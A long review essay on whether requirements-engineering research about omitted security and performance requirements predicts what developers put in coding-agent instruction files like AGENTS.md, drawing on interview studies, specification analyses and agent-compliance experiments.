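# Do studies of omitted software requirements predict what coding agents are told about security?

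## Security requirements, instruction files and the question between them

A software requirement is something a program must do, or a quality it must have, to meet the needs of the people who order it, use it or are affected by it. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with finding and recording these requirements. Its researchers have long reported that people leave out requirements such as security and speed. They have proposed remedies that include checklists and written descriptions of what an attacker might do with the system, known as misuse cases.

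Since 2025 many developers have also been writing instructions for coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (a project's folder of code, with its history), edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Projects that use one often keep an instruction file, a text file with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads as guidance at the start of a session. An early survey, *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), found security in only 14.8% of these files. This looks similar to the omission of security from specifications, and it raises two questions. Does the research on specifications predict what people write in instruction files? And do its remedies still work when the reader is a model instead of a human team?

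### What counts as a security requirement

In an online shop, "A customer can reset a forgotten password" is a functional requirement because it states something the system must do. "A customer's list of past orders appears within one second while five hundred people are shopping" is a non-functional requirement because it states how well the system must do something. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025), the reference text for a professional certificate in the field, divides non-functional requirements into qualities, such as speed or reliability, and constraints. Constraints narrow the choice of solutions further than the functions and qualities already do. For example, the shop might be required to keep its data on servers in Europe.

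The same glossary gives "requirement" three meanings: a need that somebody perceives, a property the system shall have, and the written record of either. Something can be a requirement in one of these senses but not in another. For example, the shop's owner surely wants customers not to read one another's orders, but may never tell anybody. This is an unstated requirement, one that matters to the system but appears in no document or prompt that the builder receives. Elicitation is the work of finding such requirements. Someone who asks the owner "who should see an order?" may learn that the warehouse needs the delivery address but should not see the payment details.

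A security requirement can be functional or non-functional depending on how it is worded. Glinz's 2007 conference paper, *On Non-Functional Requirements*, writes one such requirement in three ways. A requirement that the system prevent unauthorized access to customer data is non-functional. It remains so with a number attached, such as a chance below one in 100,000 that an intruder gets in. A requirement that the database give out customer data only to users who have identified themselves by name and password is functional, although it addresses the same concern. The wording also determines how people can check the result. They can test a function and measure a number, but they must rely mostly on judgment for a quality stated without a number. Glinz thinks performance largely avoids this problem because engineers already agree to measure it in time and volume, whereas for security the people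 involved must first agree on a measure.

The third version would not fully protect the shop's orders. Every customer has a user name and a password, but a program could check the login and then display whichever order number is in the web address. That program would satisfy the third version, yet customer 17 could read customer 18's orders by changing a digit. The shop also needs to require that an order page open only for the account that placed the order and for the staff who ship it. Because grammatical form determines so little, the simplest definition of "security requirement" is any statement of what needs protection, from whom or in what way, whether it is written as a function or as a limit.

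Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008), in *Security Requirements Engineering*, derive security requirements from assets, the things of value in a system, by asking what action on them would do harm. If somebody erases the customer records, for example, the company loses revenue, so preventing that is a security goal. An analyst turns the goal into a requirement by writing it as a constraint on one of the system's functions, precise enough to hand to a designer. In an online shop, the asset might be the order history, the harm a stranger learning a customer's address, and the constrained function "view an order". Haley and colleagues want this form because people otherwise tend to express security as bad things that must never happen, which can be verified only by showing that no counterexample exists.

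They also tie security to context. A spreadsheet program has no confidentiality goal until an executive loads confidential figures into it. They cite CardSystems Solutions, which exposed details of some 40 million credit cards because it stored old transaction data where attackers could reach it and left that data out of its security planning. The shop's rule about the warehouse also depends on context. It is a domain-specific security requirement, one that follows from how the customer's business works, and no general list of good practice would include it. A ban on storing passwords in plain text, by contrast, suits nearly any system with a login.

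### What an instruction file is

An instruction file for the shop could be as short as this invented one:

```
# Shop backend
Python and PostgreSQL. Order code lives in `orders/`.
- Run `make test` before every commit.
- Prices are whole cents, never decimals.
- New pages reuse the layout in `templates/base.html`.
```

AGENTS.md is an open format with no required fields, so a file can follow it without mentioning security. The format's website describes the file as a "README for agents", after the introductory file that most repositories keep for human visitors, and counts more than 60,000 open-source projects that use it. The site suggests "Security considerations" as a section, so an author who reads the instructions will at least have seen the idea.

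The agent reads the file again in every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with an empty context window (the text a model has available to it) and loads CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's help article *Give Claude context*, the full text is inserted as a message directly after the system prompt. OpenAI's agent Codex does something similar. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex joins the files in order from the top of the project down to the folder where it is working, so a file in a payments folder can override a general one. By default, it stops adding files at 32 KiB. A rule about orders at the top level of the shop's repository is therefore in the agent's context whether it is working on refunds or the colour of a button. The rule is still not binding, because Anthropic describes the contents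 as "context, not enforced configuration" and directs developers who need to block an action for certain to a separate script that runs before the agent acts.

One person usually maintains the instruction file. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, collected 3,387 files from 1,000 repositories and found a median of one author and two recorded changes among the 448 files whose edits they could trace. The agent sometimes writes the first version. With Claude Code's `/init` command, the agent explores the code and drafts a file of build commands, test commands and any conventions it detects, which the developer is supposed to review. This is an odd starting point for security, because the draft is based on what the code already does. If the shop's order pages already check who owns an order, the draft may record that convention.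 If they do not, the agent cannot learn from the code that the shop owner wants the check.

Instruction files come late, whereas a specification would ordinarily be written before the software. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that repositories were on average between 995 and 1,568 days old, depending on the tool, when the file first appeared. The files are also short, with median lengths from about 335 words for Codex to 535 for GitHub Copilot, though one Claude Code file ran to 329 lines in 74 sections. They grow by small additions, and between 59% and 67% of them changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). However, Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, looked at 155 AGENTS.md files and found that half had never changed.

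Anthropic advises developers to treat the file as "a living onboarding doc, not a spec", to keep it under roughly 200 lines, and to add a line when Claude gets something wrong twice. If the shop's file follows this advice and has no line about who may open an order, it may be that nobody thought of it, that the code already handles it, or that the agent hasn't made the mistake twice yet. The same gap in a specification for a shop that hasn't been built is much easier to read as an oversight.

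### The author's side and the reader's side

What people write in an instruction file is one question, and how that text, or the lack of it, affects the agent's code is another. The older research bears on both, since it reports that people omit security and its remedies assume that writing security down changes what a team builds. It could easily be right about one question and wrong about the other.

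Suppose that, as a reader of the older studies would expect, the shop's file doesn't say who may open an order. A developer asks the agent for a page that prints invoices, and the agent copies the ownership check from the existing order page. The file's author left the requirement out, as predicted, but the agent still implemented it.

Now suppose the agent leaves out the check twice, and the developer adds a line to the instruction file: "Every order query filters by the logged-in customer." The fear that the agent would omit the check was justified, but the forecast that the developer would omit security requirements was wrong, because this short file contains a rather good one. If the agent ignores that line a month later when it writes a nightly export of orders, then even the simplest remedy, stating the requirement, has failed.

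There is evidence that code does diverge from written text in this way. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits that agents had made in the same repositories. For each instruction that should leave a visible trace, a model wrote a small script to check whether a commit complied. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they never followed. Part of that split arises because about a quarter of the instructions had only one commit to check against, so they could score only 0% or 100%. The method also excludes instructions such as "run the linter" (a tool that flags suspect code), because they leave nothing in the files to inspect.

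Experiments can isolate more cleanly how instruction files affect the agents that read them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) gives agents the same tasks with no instruction file, with a file drafted by a model, and, where the project had one, with the developers' own file. Voria and colleagues summarize the results as slightly lower success with the model's draft, slightly higher success with the developers' file, and about 20% higher cost. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times on 17 real tasks and could not detect any effect on correctness, with enough data to rule out one larger than 10 to 15 percentage points. Khatri concluded that the agents failed because they lacked the skill to build the feature, and seldom because they lacked knowledge that a file could have supplied.

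Neither experiment settles much about security, because both score whether the agent completed the task. An invoice page that shows customer 18's order to customer 17 would pass unless someone had written a test for the wrong customer. An instruction file might well affect whether the agent adds an ownership check without changing the success rate.

### What a prediction has to get right

Predicting that security will be rare is too easy, because short files leave out most things. In the sample of Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, performance is about as scarce as security and the user interface is scarcer. Somebody who knew only the typical length of the files might have guessed this without reading any requirements research. How rare security appears also depends on how it is measured. Shanto and colleagues, with different categories and a newer sample, found security in 29.9% of files,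 averaged over four formats. Voria and colleagues counted single instructions and found that security made up 1.4% of those that were explicit and actionable. Older studies don't all find security to be rare either. In the industrial specifications behind *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (2016), security was the most frequent class of non-functional requirement.

A more testable prediction would specify which security requirements get written down. If authors leave out what seems obvious to them, the shop's file should lack the ban on plain-text passwords but include the unusual rule about the warehouse. If they leave out what they do not know, the file should show roughly the reverse, with familiar slogans present and the domain-specific rule missing. Both explanations predict a low total, so only the contents of the file could distinguish them.

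Instruction files complicate the comparison because they govern the agent's conduct as well as the product. OpenAI's sample rule "Never rotate API keys without notifying the security channel" concerns how someone works on the payments service. Anthropic's example "all API routes need auth middleware" is a requirement on the software itself, because it means that every entry point to the program must check who is calling. Glinz's classification starts by separating requirements on the system from requirements on the working process. The research on specifications is mainly about the system, so a file full of rules on handling keys would not refute it, and a count that combines both kinds of requirement cannot confirm it.

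The way an instruction is phrased also matters. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found five styles of writing in 50 sections on coding conventions. An instruction for the shop might be written in each style as follows: "order pages check the owner" (descriptive); "check the owner on every order page" (prescriptive); "never show an order to another customer" (prohibitive); "check the owner, because order numbers are easy to guess" (explanatory); and "if a page accepts an order number, check the owner" (conditional). If Haley and colleagues are right that people think of security as bad things to prevent, lines about security should be prohibitions more often than lines about testing or layout. This could be tested on a few hundred instruction files.

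A library that sharpens photographs has little to protect, so its instruction file may not need to mention security. The shop, however, holds addresses and payment details. By Haley and colleagues' account of context, security instructions should be concentrated in repositories like the shop's, and gaps there should matter more. Shanto and colleagues compared projects by popularity and found instruction files in 66.2% of the more popular half of their repositories and 50.2% of the rest. But popularity is a poor measure of what an attacker could take, since an obscure shop would have more to lose than a famous image library.

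## Why security and performance requirements go unstated: explanations and interviews

The shop's owner could have several reasons for never mentioning that customers must not read one another's orders. Perhaps the owner doesn't know that a web shop can leak orders, thinks the point is obvious, or believes somebody else is taking care of it. Requirements researchers have proposed all three explanations and a few more. The reason matters for instruction files because it affects which requirements an author leaves out.

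### Customers ask for functions

Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, interviewed 26 developers, architects, security engineers and project managers from 15 companies. The interviews lasted 34 to 95 minutes, and participants averaged 8.4 years of experience in their roles. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and counted how many participants supported, contradicted or did not mention each one. Nineteen participants agreed that projects usually lack initial security requirements, none disagreed and seven did not mention it.

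The participants mostly traced this to their customers. Outside regulated fields, companies wait for the customer to say what needs protecting and against whom, and the customer rarely can. One developer described a customer who wanted a medical device to be secure but had no particular attack in mind. The device didn't send or store data over a network, and only a doctor could reach it, so it was hard to work out what an attack would look like. Only participants from regulated fields, such as cars and banking, reported starting with a well-defined list of security features (functions such as login or encryption that protect a system), which they took from laws and standards. This fits the participants' explanation, since the customer's knowledge matters much less in those fields.

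Customers also have other priorities. Of the 26 participants, 22 agreed that people regard security as important, but less so than functionality, and seven said that customers see no business value in it. A developer of real-estate software gave the order of priority as "functionality, performance, security".

Many teams have a product owner, who stands in for the customer and decides what the team builds next. In *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications*, Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2020) draw on earlier research to argue that product owners often lack security knowledge and that most agile teams have no security expert to make up for it. Agile teams usually write requirements as user stories, which are short descriptions of something a user wants to do. A literature review they cite lists the poor fit between user stories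 and quality requirements as one of twelve challenges. For example, "As a customer, I want to see my past orders" is a natural story, but it has no obvious place for the requirement that customers can't see each other's orders.

A survey of a wider group gives some support. In *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice*, Vogelsang, Eckhardt and colleagues (2020) asked practitioners in February 2016 whether they agreed with 21 statements from the research literature. They kept 103 of the 109 completed responses. Most respondents agreed that elicitation concentrates on functions and that many quality requirements remain undiscovered, but most disagreed that quality requirements often go undocumented. On this account, quality requirements are missed before anybody starts writing, and people do write down the ones they discover. The very few respondents from the railway sector objected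 to the claims about elicitation.

Customers' ignorance is a less useful explanation for instruction files than its support would suggest. AGENTS.md files are usually written by developers, the group that complained about customers in these interviews, rather than by customers. If customers' ignorance were the only reason requirements go unstated, instruction files should cover security better than specifications do.

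### Harm is hard to write down

People tend to think of security as preventing harm, and Haley and colleagues connect this habit with two further difficulties. First, hardly anybody accepts partial success in security. Most shop owners would be satisfied with a page that loads within a second 99 times out of 100, but not with an order page that shows other people's orders one time in 100. Second, the sensible amount to spend on security depends on how likely an attack is and how much it would cost, which the shop's owner may have no way to estimate.

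People who write requirements often avoid these difficulties by naming a mechanism. In *Security Requirements for the Rest of Us*, Tøndel, Jaatun and Meland compared nine published approaches to security requirements and found no agreement on what a security requirement is. They repeat Firesmith's complaint that requirements engineers have little security training and so confuse a requirement with the usual means of meeting it. The shop's password rule is an example, because it names a mechanism but doesn't say whose orders a logged-in customer may see. Tøndel and colleagues also have the impression that projects elicit too few security requirements, but they did not measure this.

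Specialists do not share a definition either. For *How do practitioners reason about security requirements?* (2024), Provenzano and Jongeling interviewed eight cybersecurity experts at eight companies, with an average of 14 years' experience in security. Each expert rated ten requirements on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "absolutely" a security requirement and explained the rating. If the ratings are reduced to yes or no, at least six of the eight experts agreed on each of nine requirements. They split five to three on the tenth, a rule that the system register real persons as customers.

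The experts' reasons varied much more than their ratings. Five experts rated a requirement about denial-of-service attacks (attempts to make a system unavailable) as "absolutely" about security, but they reached that rating in four different ways. For example, one looked for an attacker, and two asked whether the system's availability was at risk. Provenzano and Jongeling distinguish five patterns of reasoning across the eight interviews. Each expert consistently used one pattern, learned mostly from company processes, security standards and past work. Two experts neither knew nor used any of the methods researchers have published.

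The study was about recognising security requirements and did not examine why people omit them, but one result suggests a possible reason. The researchers included a rule that a system log every check of a medicine against the drugs that had not worked for the patient. The research paper the rule came from treats it as a security requirement because the log shows who did what, but six of the eight experts said it was not a security requirement. The experts may have been right. But if experienced people can read such a rule without connecting it to security, an author listing security requirements could easily leave it out without noticing.

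### The builder is supposed to know

For *Non-Functional Requirements in Software Architecture Practice* (2012), Ameller, Ayala and colleagues interviewed 13 software architects from 12 organisations in Spain, each about a single project. In ten of the projects the architect alone supplied the non-functional requirements. The clients led the work in the other three, which were outsourced projects for an aerospace department, a software company and a bank. Nine of the 13 architects wrote none of these requirements down.

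Some interviewees saw no need to state these requirements. One called performance and security "default requirements of any project", and another could not imagine a system that was not secure. Four trusted the underlying technology to take care of some qualities. One team, for example, gave no thought to the security of its documents because it stored them in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management system. Haley and colleagues call this a trust assumption, a decision to rely on some part of the world to behave as expected. They point out that people often make such decisions without noticing.

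Calling the nine architects careless would be a little unfair. None of the 13 had "software architect" as a job title, and nine of them were also developers on the project. Someone who decides that order pages must check ownership and then writes those pages can keep the requirement in their head, but this causes problems when somebody else writes the code.

The participants in Hermann and colleagues' study also rely on developers to know their trade. In 23 of the 26 cases, they reported that ordinary developers implement security features as part of their everyday work, and 20 said that their companies count on the secure defaults of frameworks and cloud providers. Fifteen described a baseline that goes into nearly every system, typically login, access rights, input validation and logging. An unstated requirement can therefore still end up in the product if it is part of this baseline. The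 shop's rule that the warehouse may see an address but not the payment details is not part of it.

Hermann and colleagues also cite a study by Klivan and others, who found that developers of open-source projects rarely tell contributors about their security practices but expect them to follow sensible ones. This situation is probably the nearest precedent for an instruction file in a public repository. In both cases, the maintainer knows the project well and expects the newcomer, whether a person or an agent, to know how to program safely.

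The interviews support ignorance as the explanation for customers, who leave out what they do not know, and obviousness for architects, who leave out what they take for granted. Someone writing an instruction file is more like an architect, which suggests that the file is more likely to omit the ban on plain-text passwords than the unusual rule about the warehouse. The comparison is imperfect, though, because many developers know little about security. In the study by Hermann and colleagues, eighteen participants agreed that non-experts lack basic security knowledge, and the researchers applied this to developers as well as customers.

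### No owner, no measure and no time

A requirement can also be missed because two people each think it is the other's job to ask about it. In the survey by Vogelsang and colleagues, architects tended to agree that architects elicit most quality requirements, and requirements engineers tended to disagree. Both groups may have been describing their own companies correctly, but where they work together, each could assume the other has asked about security.

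They may also mean different things by the same words. Several of the Spanish architects needed an explanation of terms such as "availability", and one said that maintainability mattered because a working system cannot be changed, which is nearly the opposite of what the term means. Without an agreed measure, a developer who has spent a week on security cannot show a measured improvement. Two participants in the study by Hermann and colleagues said that the need for security maintenance often becomes apparent only when somebody finds or exploits a weakness.

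Time pressure makes all of this worse. *The Lack of Shared Understanding of Non-Functional Requirements in Continuous Software Engineering* (Werner, Li and colleagues, 2020) provides the most concrete evidence, from three small companies that release software in rapid, automated steps. The researchers narrowed 30,503 entries in the companies' task trackers down to 41 pieces of rework. Staff confirmed that each arose because people did not share an understanding of some non-functional requirement. The researchers then went through these tasks with a developer and a manager from each company and asked what had gone wrong.

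A fast pace of change was a factor in 33 of the tasks, lack of knowledge about the business in 29, and poor communication in 15. A manager said one quality was neglected because the product had to be out and just needed to work. The staff considered 78% of the misunderstandings avoidable. These explanations are stronger evidence than a general opinion that deadlines are bad for quality, because each one concerns a specific task.

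However, studying rework misses problems that nobody has noticed, because a task gets into the tracker only after somebody sees that something is wrong. If the shop's order pages had leaked addresses unnoticed for a year, there would have been no rework to study. The qualities that came up most often were reliability or availability (17 tasks), maintainability (16), usability (15) and extensibility (14), and a lack of any of these annoys users or developers sooner or later.

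The three companies worked towards a common understanding of these qualities only when a regulation required it, shortcuts in the code had piled up, an important customer complained or the service failed. One company discovered that its design could not handle a major customer's unusually large dataset, and many of its developers learned only then what performance the system needed. Similarly, six participants told Hermann and colleagues that customers consider security only after something has gone wrong.

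### Performance can be measured, but somebody has to measure it

The shop's owner can ask for a page to load in one second, and a developer can time it. This made a difference to what the Spanish architects tested. Eight of the 13 interviewed tested at least one quality, and six of those tested efficiency, which covers speed. None mentioned testing security, although some had called both efficiency and security default requirements. In the survey by Vogelsang and colleagues, 86% of respondents rejected the claim that testing quality requirements is impossible. Respondents who considered security important for their systems were more inclined to accept the claim.

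People do not always state performance requirements in advance, even though performance is measurable. One Spanish client never mentioned that pages had to load within two seconds and complained afterwards. A developer in the study by Werner and colleagues said that performance "is never a high priority until somebody says it doesn't work for me". Performance can also be harder to measure than the load time of a single page. At the same company, a newly connected outside service slowed the system badly, but the team took a few weeks to notice and trace the problem because so many other changes were under way.

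There is also direct counter-evidence. *Tailoring Stakeholder Interests to Task-Oriented Functional Requirements* (2022) reports on interviews about how precisely companies define their requirements in numbers. The companies in that case study defined security and maintainability most precisely and were less interested in precision about performance, so being easy to measure is evidently not enough to get a requirement written down.

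Security and performance requirements are probably both missing at the start, but performance requirements seem likely to be added sooner. Customers notice a slow page and complain, and the complaint is easy to express as a number, whereas a customer does not notice when another customer reads their order.

### How far to trust the interviews

Interviews can reveal why people omit requirements. Without them, it would be hard to guess that an architect leaves out security because SharePoint is supposed to handle it. But interviews are poor at establishing how often this happens. Hermann and colleagues recruited through personal networks, professional associations and referrals, so their 19 out of 26 does not mean that 73% of projects lack security requirements. Nor can the seven who did not mention the subject be counted as disagreeing. The study also did not interview the customers whom participants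 blamed for the missing requirements, and those customers might have said that nobody asked them.

All but one of those participants described some effort to consider security from early on, and none said that their company neglects it altogether. Seventeen reported threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. Projects can start without security requirements and acquire some later.

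People also describe their work more favourably than test results might justify. Eleven of the 13 Spanish architects said that their projects had met all the non-functional requirements by the end, but only eight had tested any, and none of those had tested more than three types. Hermann and colleagues had no access to their participants' code or documents, so they could not check the participants' accounts against them.

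This may be why the studies disagree about documentation. Nine of 13 architects in the study by Ameller and colleagues documented no qualities, but 88% of respondents to another part of the 2016 questionnaire said they did. *How Do Software Architects Specify and Validate Quality Requirements?*, which combines interviews with a survey, also reports that people commonly specify quality requirements, though they rarely check them with automated tools. The Spanish projects were mostly small and not critical, which probably explains part of the difference. The questions also differ, and a company that writes down one response time can truthfully say that it documents qualities. A person who never thought of a requirement also can't report omitting it. Researchers can only determine how much people write down by examining documents, as some have done with specifications.

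### Six predictions for instruction files

None of these researchers studied instruction files. The predictions below are inferences from their findings, and a count of real files could contradict each of them.

1. Fewer files will contain security instructions than build or test instructions. Teams put working functions first, and an author soon notices when the agent cannot run the program.
2. Authors will cover the security topics that they already work with. In the interviews by Hermann and colleagues, all 16 participants who discussed the matter said that developers choose security features from experience. Fourteen people named login checks when first asked about security features, but only five named input validation and two named logging. More people remembered both later in the conversation. Instruction files should show the same order.
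3. Lines about security will name features more often than checks. "Use the login library" will be more common than "test that customer 17 cannot open customer 18's order". Only three participants in the same study said that developers write tests for behaviour that must not occur.
4. The wording will be vague. Phrases such as "follow security best practices" will outnumber rules that say who may do what to which data.
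5. Projects in regulated fields will have more security instructions, and more exact ones, than other projects of similar size.
6. Authors will add most security rules in later edits, after an incident or a bad change, and few will be in the first version.

The second and third of these depend most specifically on what the interviews found, and the first depends on it least.

### Where a model as reader could upset them

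A human team can work with a vague requirement because people can ask about it. A developer who reads "orders must be secure" can ask the owner who should see them, or consult the colleague who knows about access rights. A coding agent can ask only whoever is running the session, and it may proceed without asking. If vague requirements lead to bad code, attentive writers could start being more exact than they were with colleagues. They could equally stay vague because the model seems to interpret "secure" correctly. Finding out how models fill such gaps requires experiments.

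A model may also write the instruction file. The predictions that security will be rare and will follow the author's expertise both assume that the author is a person with limited time and knowledge. An agent drafting the file can add a security section in almost no extra time, and can cover topics the developer has never studied. A survey would then find more instructions about security, even though no developer had thought harder about it. To test either prediction fairly, researchers would need to separate the lines people wrote from those they merely accepted, which is difficult from the text alone.

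Human teams dislike checks partly because they take hours and require somebody who enjoys trying to break software. An agent can run a security scanner whenever its instruction file includes the command, and developers already fill these files with commands. Instructions such as "run the scanner before every commit" could plausibly be more common than any description of a login. That would contradict the prediction about features and checks, but it would provide little evidence about whether the older research was right about people.

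The expectation about regulated projects assumes that authors put their obligations where the builder will read them. But a bank writes its security requirements partly for auditors, who are unlikely to read CLAUDE.md. It may keep the rules in policy documents and enforce them with automated checks that block any unsafe change, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Its instruction file could then contain as little about security as a hobby project's.

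When developers write rules in response to failures, writing for an agent instead of a colleague could lead them to write more rules or fewer. A colleague who once left out the ownership check will probably remember the mistake, but an agent that starts each session with an empty context window will not. The developer therefore has a stronger reason to write the correction down, and Anthropic encourages this by advising developers to add a line after a repeated mistake. But somebody must first notice the mistake. Anyone who reads the change can see a password that the agent has copied into the code, whereas a missing ownership check is easy to overlook because there is no faulty line to see. Files that grow by correction should therefore collect rules about visible mistakes much faster than rules about omissions.

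The assumption that the builder already knows the requirements may be the most likely to fail. A model's training data probably includes more about password storage than most developers have read, so leaving out the general rules could do little harm. But the model has no source for the warehouse rule unless the code or some other document contains it. The Spanish architects who kept such rules in their heads often wrote the code as well. When a developer hands the coding to an agent, the developer still knows the rule, but the agent writes the query.

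## What written specifications contain: field studies

Few companies let outsiders read their specifications, so studies of what specifications contain are based on a small number of documents, which researchers often chose because they were available.

### Eleven Swedish procurement specifications

In Sweden, the specifications that public authorities write when they buy software are public documents. Wilander and Gustavsson, in *Security Requirements* (2005), used a commercial database of purchases to find eleven of them, for systems under construction between 2003 and 2005. Most of the buyers were towns or county councils. The purchases included a billing system for water and rubbish collection, two payroll systems, a medical advice line and the Stockholm road toll.

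Wilander and Gustavsson found 216 security requirements and sorted them by subject and type. Of these, 164 were functional, such as a rule that the system log users out automatically. Another 46 were non-functional, such as a minimum uptime. Only six were security assurance requirements, which call for someone to check the system's security.

All eleven specifications covered access control, meaning who may see or change what. The published table has a figure for only ten of them, perhaps because two specifications covered it by citing a standard. Access control, logging and login together account for 116 of the 216 requirements. Only three specifications asked for any communication to be encrypted. Input validation, which means checking what users or other programs send in, appears once in the table, although many common attacks work by sending a program input it does not expect.

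Of the six assurance requirements, four require the supplier to follow an ISO/IEC standard for managing security, one requires an analysis of fraud risk, and one requires a stress test of the system's availability. None explicitly requires anyone to test the system by trying to break into it.

Wilander and Gustavsson argue that buyers need assurance requirements to specify more secure systems. Their reason, taken from the software testers Thompson and Whittaker, is that an ordinary bug makes a program depart from its specification, while a program with a security bug often does everything the specification requires and something else besides. The shop's order page, for example, could meet every requirement and still open other customers' orders, which a tester who checks only the listed requirements has no reason to try.

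All eleven specifications mentioned security, and most went into detail on at least some subjects. The buyers wrote down features that a user or an administrator would notice, but mostly left out protection that works out of sight, along with nearly all checking. Simply forgetting about security would not produce this pattern. The people Hermann and colleagues interviewed two decades later thought of security in a similar order, with login checks well ahead of input validation. Logging is an exception, since the Swedish buyers wrote a lot about it but few interviewees mentioned it at first.

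### Detail follows the local expert

The level of detail also varied within a single document. Seven towns buying an electronic trading system wrote eight requirements on what the log should record. The same specification has one sentence on digital signatures: "The system should be able to handle the use of electronic signatures". One of the payroll specifications covers backups thoroughly, even requiring that they be made automatically and while the system is running, but is almost as brief about signatures.

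Wilander and Gustavsson call this phenomenon "local heroes". An organisation that employs an expert on backups, for example, writes detailed and fairly complete requirements for them, but covers a subject without an expert in one sentence. They doubt that organisations leave such sentences vague on purpose, because a buyer who mentions signatures presumably wants secure ones. The ISO/IEC standard lists several points about signatures that the towns could have specified, such as key length.

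The pattern suggests that these buyers left out what they didn't know about, rather than what seemed obvious to them. If people omitted what seemed obvious, the backup expert would have been the least likely to mention backups. Login, probably the most familiar security feature, would also have been rare, but it was among the most common subjects.

However, these buyers were writing for suppliers they had not yet chosen. They had good reason to state even the obvious, since a supplier can charge extra for anything the contract doesn't mention. The Spanish architects, who often wrote the code themselves, had no such reason. Buyers may therefore leave requirements out of a tender because they don't know about them, whereas a team may leave them out of its own notes because they seem obvious.

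Wilander and Gustavsson also inferred the local heroes from the text. They did not speak to the people who wrote the specifications, and interviews followed only in 2007. A town could have a long section on backups because it had once lost its data, or because somebody copied the section from an earlier tender. Wilander and Gustavsson also did not have the risk analyses behind the documents, so they could not tell whether a town had decided against encryption or had never considered it. They therefore judged whether each specification was consistent, and avoided calling individual requirements good or bad.

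The age of the systems also matters. A buyer in 2003 who did not ask for encrypted traffic might well have received a system without it, but many hosting services now encrypt web traffic by default. The same omission would be less dangerous today and harder to interpret.

### Does being non-functional keep security out?

Three-quarters of the security requirements in the Swedish specifications were functional. This fits poorly with the popular explanation that writers omit security requirements because they are non-functional. According to this explanation, writers leave out non-functional requirements because they find them vague, hard to test and hard to attach to any one part of the system.

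Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández tested the distinction between functional and non-functional requirements in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* They obtained 11 specifications from five companies, for systems in fields such as finance, railways and traffic management. The specifications contained 1,841 requirements, of which the companies had labelled 346 as non-functional or quality-related. The researchers excluded 56 of these, mostly because they concerned the working process or were too unclear to interpret. They split any of the rest that made several demands, which produced 530 separate requirements.

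They then asked whether each requirement describes the system's behaviour or its representation, meaning how somebody builds or describes it. "The system must react within 10 milliseconds" describes behaviour, and "the software must be written in Java" describes representation. Of the 530 requirements, 396 (74.7%) describe behaviour. For 273 of those, just over half of the 530, the behaviour is visible from outside the system, so a tester could have written an ordinary system test for it.

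Of the 530 requirements, 104 (19.6%) concerned security and 58 (10.9%) concerned efficiency. An unexpectedly large share of the security requirements seemed to concern representation, but on closer inspection Eckhardt and colleagues found that many of these only cite a standard, for example by rating the confidentiality of a connection as "high" in some classification. Excluding those citations, about 54% of the remaining security requirements describe behaviour visible from outside the system, 39% describe behaviour inside it, and only 7% describe representation.

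This weakens the popular explanation in two ways. The companies wrote down security more often than any other quality, even though they filed it under "non-functional". And most of what they wrote has the same form as a functional requirement, so the form would not have stopped them from writing more. For example, "the system refuses to show an order to anyone but its owner" has the same form as "the customer can cancel an order".

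The study does not refute the idea that a security requirement's form affects whether it is written down, because it covers only written requirements. Perhaps those that are easy to express as behaviour are written down and the rest are left out. The sample also includes only requirements that the companies themselves had labelled "non-functional", so it would miss a rule about passwords in the functional part of a specification. Eckhardt and colleagues planned to examine the other 1,495 requirements later.

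A requirement's label can still cause problems after the requirement is written down. About one in five of the 530 were functional requirements that the companies had mislabelled as non-functional. Eckhardt and colleagues worry that such requirements won't be tested properly, because teams usually test non-functional requirements less thoroughly. They have also seen companies put functional and non-functional requirements in separate documents, after which the software failed an outside firm's acceptance tests.

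How much a specification covered security also depended on the type of system. In business software, most of the labelled requirements concerned security or functionality. In embedded systems, such as railway equipment, reliability was the largest class. Some specifications were already old in 2016, and one requires the system to run on OS/2, an IBM operating system from the 1980s.

### Performance and security in one mobile-phone specification

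A single large specification allows a closer comparison of security with performance. Berntsson Svensson, Olsson and Regnell (2013), in *An investigation of how quality requirements are specified in industrial practice*, analysed a document that a phone manufacturer with more than 5,000 employees gave to the supplier of its software and hardware platform. It contains 2,178 requirements in 20 subject areas. Two to ten experts usually wrote the requirements for each area. The company had reused the document over several generations of phones, adding new requirements and deleting obsolete ones.

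The three researchers, all at Lund University, classified 827 of the requirements (38%) as quality requirements, including those that combined a quality with a function. Of these, 465 contained a number. The averages conceal a very large difference between subjects:

| | Quality requirements | With a number | Share with a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (speed and resources) | 323 | 264 | 82% |
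| Security | 93 | 3 | 3% |
| All quality requirements | 827 | 465 | 56% |

But a requirement can be specific without containing a number. One of the specification's security requirements reads "Support for X.509 certificates with MD2_RSA signature", which names a format for digital certificates and a method of signing them. A tester can check whether the software supports both. Berntsson Svensson and colleagues conclude that much of security is hard to express in numbers and that a method aimed only at quantifying requirements would overlook it. Glinz took a slightly different view, suggesting that people could quantify security if they first agreed on a measure.

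More than half of the quantified performance requirements give one exact value with no acceptable range, and the specification gives no reason for those values. A developer who reads "4.2 seconds" cannot tell whether 4.3 would be a failure. The security requirement about certificates is clearer in this respect.

Security is well represented in this document. Its subject area has 90 requirements, more than the number of quality requirements in the camera, display and messaging areas combined. The experts resemble local heroes, except that the company assigned them to every area in advance. But reliability has only five quality requirements out of 827, and maintainability has fewer than the researchers expected for a platform that the company reuses in many phones. Having experts for each subject area does not guarantee that somebody will cover a quality that applies to all of them.

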